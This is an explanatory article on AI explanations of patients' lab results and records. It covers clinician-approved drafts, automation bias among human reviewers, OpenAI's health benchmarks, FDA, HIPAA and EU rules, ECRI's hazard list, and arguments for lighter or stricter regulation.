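If a record still lists lisinopril two years after the patient stopped taking it, a doctor who knows this can catch an error that any check against the record would miss. Some hospitals therefore have a clinician approve each explanation before the patient gets it. Consumer chatbots answer immediately, and a clinician sees the explanation only if the patient shares it.

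| | Clinician-approved explanation | Consumer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| When it reaches the patient | After a clinician has read it | Within seconds |
| Who can catch an error first | The clinician | The patient |
| Who can compare the model's text with a corrected version | The hospital | Usually nobody |
| Does the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, apply? | Yes | Usually not |

### Stanford's approved drafts

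At Stanford Health Care in California, a language model drafts a comment on a lab, imaging or pathology result, and a physician edits or approves it before it goes to the patient. *AI tool assists doctors in sharing lab results* (Armitage, 2025) describes a first trial with 10 primary care physicians and a second with 24. The hospital must release the raw result as soon as it is ready, so a patient may ask a chatbot about it before the approved comment arrives.

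Shah, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Clinician Perspectives on AI-Generated Drafts of Patient Test Result Explanations*, surveyed clinicians during a larger pilot in early 2025, when the tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 244 clinicians who had used it at least once, 93 answered. Of those 93, 72% found it useful for lab results. They estimated that it saved a median of 1.1 minutes per result, with answers ranging from 5 minutes saved to 3.3 minutes lost.

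The written comments were less favorable about accuracy. Of 16 remarks on the subject, 13 were negative, including a complaint about "some labs not addressed or incorrectly addressed." These clinicians had evidently caught some errors. But the survey measured opinions, and nobody checked the messages that were sent, so it can't show how many errors the clinicians missed.

### How much clinicians change

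Researchers have more evidence on a similar tool, which drafts replies to patients' portal messages. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, studied 162 Stanford clinicians. On average they used 20% of the drafts, and the time they spent reading and writing did not change, according to Physician's Weekly. In New York, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the drafts, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software there drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read.

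Clinicians who do use a draft nearly always edit it first, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. These edits do not necessarily correct errors. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had nine eye doctors answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, some from scratch and some by revising a model's draft. Much of the editing adapted generic answers to local practice and to what patients expected. Telling the model what to change took the doctors less effort than typing the changes themselves, but it introduced new errors.

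Researchers at Dartmouth College estimated how much editing drafts need by comparing them with replies that clinicians had written. Their paper, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), counts the content a clinician could keep, would delete and would have to add:

score = 2 × kept ÷ (2 × kept + deleted + added)

The team analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors and also tested drafts from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that the drafts were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The team scored drafts by how much a clinician would change them. If a clinician would keep four sentences of a ten-sentence draft, delete six and add two, the score is twice the four kept sentences divided by the 16 sentences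 in the draft and edited version combined, or 0.5. Deleting a pleasantry affects the score as much as deleting a medication error, so the score measures the clinician's workload better than the danger to patients.

### What reviewers miss

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, by Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), a physician examined 100 of Stanford's unedited AI drafts of patient messages and found errors in 57. The true rate is probably lower, because the researchers chose about half the sample from drafts that an automatic checker had flagged. Many of the errors were about how the clinic handles requests, not about medical facts. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 7% of the GPT-4 drafts in an older study would have been unsafe if left unedited.

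Human review can remove most errors. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking tools, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to spot, as they are for patients. In a 2026 trial of AI-written hospital summaries, physicians used the AI's text in 57% of 384 discharges, and missing details were the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

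But reviewers can defer to the AI, a tendency called automation bias. The clearest experiment, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, used mammograms instead of written drafts. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

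| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a separate simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI.

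A lab comment should be easier to check than a mammogram, because the doctor can compare the 1.25 in the comment with the 1.52 on the screen, but the doctor still has to make that comparison. If 7 in 100 drafts are unsafe and reviewers do as well as those who corrected the speech-recognition notes, about one unsafe message gets through per 100 drafts. If they do as badly as the inexperienced radiologists, nearly six get through. These estimates combine results from very different tasks, so they only show how much depends on the reviewer's attention. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, describes the clinician in this role as "the final filter", often with little insight into how the AI reached its conclusion.

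### When the patient brings the chatbot's answer

A clinician may never get the chance to correct a consumer chatbot's explanation. Judith Miller, a 76-year-old from Milwaukee, asked her doctor about a high carbon dioxide level and a low anion gap (a figure calculated from the salts in the blood) after the doctor had told her that her tests were fine. While she waited for a reply, she gave the results to Claude, which reported nothing alarming. According to KFF Health News, four weeks and several more messages passed before the doctor ordered a repeat test and another that Miller had suggested. Both were normal.

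Claude's answer spared her some worry and helped her ask for the tests, but if it had been wrong, no one would have corrected it for a month.

Patients who tell their doctor about a chatbot's answer seem willing to accept correction. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, respondents reported few disagreements between AI and their doctor. When the two disagreed, respondents rarely sided with the AI, and most asked the doctor to explain or saw another doctor. These results are self-reported, and patients who never mentioned the AI's answer to a doctor had no disagreement to report.

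### How OpenAI tests its models

Since no clinician stands between a consumer chatbot and the patient, a good deal depends on what the company does before release. OpenAI works with hundreds of physicians who write realistic health scenarios and, for each one, a rubric, meaning a list of things that a good answer should or shouldn't do. In an invented rubric for the potassium result of 5.4, an answer might earn or lose points like this:

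- mentions that the specimen was hemolyzed: 5 points
- suggests a repeat test: 3 points
- explains in plain language what potassium does: 2 points
- states a cause that the record doesn't establish: minus 4 points

An answer that does everything except mention the specimen scores 5 out of 10. One that covers all three points but blames lisinopril scores 6. The scores are close even though the faults are quite different, and neither can be converted into an error rate.

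OpenAI released HealthBench, its first public test of this kind, in 2025. It has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians in 60 countries helped build it, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Its 48,562 criteria cover seven themes, including emergency referrals and tasks with health data, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

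*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test based on what clinicians ask ChatGPT in their work. At least three physicians wrote and revised the rubric for each of its 525 tasks. The OpenAI team chose many tasks that its recent models did poorly on, and in about a third of them physicians were trying to make the model fail. The best system, a version of GPT-5.4 for clinicians, scored 59, which was higher than physicians with unlimited time, web access and the relevant specialty. OpenAI says every GPT-5.6 model scored higher than GPT-5.5 on this test.

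This is good evidence that the models can reason about medicine. But the test consists of clinicians' questions about consultations, paperwork and research, so a high score doesn't show that ChatGPT will find the comment about the specimen in fifteen years of a patient's records, or notice an out-of-date entry in the drug list.

### What OpenAI has and hasn't published

OpenAI says physicians "extensively tested" Health in ChatGPT before release, including its performance and safety with connected health data. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician at OpenAI, told reporters that the company now tests questions from users who have connected a record, according to Fierce Healthcare. The launch announcement includes no results from this testing.

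The nearest published figures are for ChatGPT for Healthcare, a separate product for hospitals and clinics. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports physicians' ratings of answers that used patients' charts for 27 tasks, such as reviewing medications or preparing for a visit. Of the 4,363 ratings, 99.1% were "safe", so about 39 were not.

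OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement what "safe" meant, how it chose the records or whether they belonged to real patients. An answer can also be safe but wrong, as when Gemini misdated a pregnancy but gave sound advice on decongestants. This product's users are also clinicians, who are more likely than patients to catch a mistake.

At the July briefing, OpenAI's Ashley Alexander said the latest GPT-5 models correctly recommend immediate emergency care more than 99% of the time, and avoid recommending it unnecessarily 99% of the time. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations, and the published account of the briefing doesn't include the number of cases or how physicians scored them. The figures are hard to reconcile with the independent test by Xiao and colleagues, in which ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 respiratory emergencies. A different mix of cases or a stricter definition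 of an emergency could explain the gap, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing OpenAI's cases.

Patients most need to know how often ChatGPT makes a mistake about a real connected record, such as a wrong value, an outdated drug, an invented result or a missing comment. Google's researchers published such rates for their research set-up with Gemini. A comparable study of Health in ChatGPT would be cheap by OpenAI's standards. At ten minutes per explanation, clinicians could review 1,000 explanations from consenting users in about 170 hours. If 3% contained a serious error, the margin of error would be about one percentage point.

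### When software counts as a medical device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act, the law behind the rapid release of test results, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* (2026), from a law firm, lists four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

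- It doesn't analyze medical images or patterns of signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
- The professional can review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely on it.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA relaxed how it applies these conditions. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. According to *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), this covers some software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease for a doctor to consider. Software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours still needs FDA review, because a doctor has little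 time to question the prediction.

A tool like Stanford's, in which a physician reads every draft, fits this framework fairly well, but a consumer chatbot doesn't because its user is a patient. Innolitics, a consultancy that advises software makers, concludes in *2026 Clinical Decision Support and General Wellness Guidance Updates* (2026) that developers generally can't claim the exemption for a tool that patients use. The FDA considers software that gives patients recommendations about diagnosis or treatment to be a device.

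Yet chatbots explain lab results to patients every day without FDA clearance. The usual justification is that a general-purpose chatbot is intended to provide information, unlike a product sold to diagnose disease. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not for diagnosis or treatment, but the FDA also considers a product's advertising, design and functions, so a disclaimer alone may not be enough. "Potassium can affect the heart's rhythm" is general information, while "Your lisinopril may be raising your potassium, so ask about changing it" is much closer to a treatment recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger note that neither January document specifically mentions AI, and it is unclear from the documents how the FDA would classify an answer like the one about lisinopril.

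### The wellness policy

The other January document covers "general wellness" products, such as fitness trackers and sleep apps. The FDA doesn't enforce device rules against them if they pose little risk and make no medical claims. It now allows some wearables that meet these conditions to display estimates of blood pressure or blood glucose.

A wellness product may also suggest that the user see a professional about a reading. According to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy*, the notification must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal, include clinical thresholds or recommend treatment. Gonzalez and Newberger object that a notification to seek medical advice will confuse people if it can't include the reason.

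These limits would rule out most useful explanations of a lab result. A chatbot can hardly explain the H beside a potassium of 5.4 without calling the result high. So the wellness policy may cover a chat about sleep or step counts, but it is a poor fit for explaining medical records. Honigman stresses that falling under the policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

The FDA issued both documents without asking for public comment, and they are not binding, so the agency could change course quickly. Wicklund (2026), in *Dangerous AI Chatbots Top ECRI's 2026 List*, reports that several states are also moving to regulate chatbots, mainly because of concern about dangerous mental health advice.

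### Why HIPAA usually doesn't apply

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, binds most health care providers, insurers and the companies that handle data on their behalf. When a patient sends a record to an app they chose, HIPAA still covers the hospital's copy but usually not the app's. Fortune notes that OpenAI doesn't describe its consumer health product as HIPAA compliant. But hospitals that use ChatGPT for Healthcare can sign an agreement with OpenAI that supports HIPAA compliance, so the same lab result can have different legal protection depending on who uploads it.

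OpenAI promises not to use connected records to train its foundation models or target ads. HIPAA wouldn't prevent most errors in an explanation anyway, because it governs who may see and share health data, not whether a chatbot interprets it correctly. It does let patients ask a provider to correct errors in the original record, as the man with the outdated lisinopril entry could.

### The European Union

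European rules also depend on a product's intended purpose, but they are stricter. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no general exemption for software whose user can check its reasoning. If the maker intends its software to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment, an outside body normally has to assess it before sale. A general chatbot can still fall outside the regulation if its maker gives it no medical purpose, so the gray area exists in Europe too.

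The two systems differ most on privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection whoever holds it, so a record keeps that protection when a patient moves it from a hospital to an app. OpenAI left the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK out of its January trial, according to Times of AI, and the July launch was for US users only. Stricter rules may be one reason. Europeans can still paste a confusing lab result into an ordinary chatbot, but the chatbot then has less of the record to correct a misunderstanding with.

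### ECRI's top hazard

ECRI, an independent American patient-safety nonprofit, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives three reasons: people widely use chatbots for health questions although nobody has validated them for that purpose, regulators don't treat them as medical devices, and chatbots sound like experts even when they are wrong. ECRI also expects rising costs and clinic closures to push more patients toward them.

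In one of ECRI's tests, a chatbot approved placing an electrosurgical return electrode, the pad that carries current safely out of the body during some operations, over a patient's shoulder blade. That placement could burn the patient. ECRI also reports that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts.

The ranking is weaker evidence about explanations of patients' records. ECRI tested general chatbots and excluded products designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*. ECRI also ranks hazards by how urgent it considers them, not by how often they cause harm. First place doesn't mean that chatbots injure more patients than mixed-up tubing, which is fifth on the list and has killed people.

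### What happens to an error after release

Suppose a chatbot tells the man with a creatinine of 1.52 that his level is 1.25 and normal. Most likely, he believes it and nobody ever learns of the mistake. If he or his doctor does notice, they can report it in several places, but none is well suited to handling such reports.

| Who notices | Where they can report it | What is likely to happen |
|---|---|---|
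| The patient | The chatbot company | The company may investigate, but the public doesn't see the total |
| The patient or doctor | The FDA's voluntary reporting program | The program is for medical products, and the chatbot may not count as one |
| The doctor | The hospital's incident system | The hospital can investigate its own care but not the chatbot |
| A hospital | A patient safety organization, such as ECRI's | Experts may look for patterns among the reports they receive |

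Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the FDA when a device may have caused a death or serious injury, but a company whose chatbot isn't a medical device doesn't have to. Even a well-reported error can be hard to investigate, as OpenAI found with Geoffrey Fowler's changing heart grades.

Better reporting channels would uncover more cases but wouldn't produce an error rate, which requires a count of all the explanations, including those whose errors nobody noticed. Hospitals that use clinician-approved AI drafts can get much closer to one. Chen and colleagues assembled 146,681 sets of patient message, AI draft and final reply from three months at Stanford, enough to measure which errors the model makes and which clinicians let through. For consumer chatbots, only the company has the conversations needed for such a count.

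### Lighter rules or stricter ones

The best argument for lighter rules is that many patients would otherwise get no explanation, or get it too late. Miller waited four weeks, and some people in KFF's spring survey had turned to AI because they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Requiring clinicians to approve every answer would bring back the wait. If 30 million people a week asked a chatbot about a result (a tenth of the number who ask ChatGPT about health) and a clinician spent one minute on each answer, the reviews would occupy about 12,500 clinicians full time, leaving less clinician time for patients.

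Advance approval is also slow compared with how quickly the models change. OpenAI replaced the model behind most users' health answers within three months of launch. If a regulator took a year to approve each version, patients would have to use older models that make more mistakes. Alexander also makes a fair point that people already search the internet for health advice, since the realistic alternative to a chatbot is often a search engine rather than a doctor.

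Supporters of stricter rules can point out that Congress exempted decision-support software from device rules on the condition that a professional could check it. Patients are much less able to check an explanation, yet in practice the software they use faces less scrutiny. Companies also have little commercial reason to publish their products' error rates. A Florida man is suing OpenAI over advice he says delayed his treatment, and has asked a court to halt ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety.

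People disagree most about requiring approval before release, because it could keep a useful tool from patients. Other rules would not delay patients' access. Regulators could require companies to publish error rates on real connected records, measure them again when they change the model, and report serious injuries as device makers do. Companies would face some expense and embarrassment. But preserving access isn't a good reason to refuse these rules, since patients who rely on a chatbot because they can't see a doctor have the most to gain from knowing how often it is wrong.
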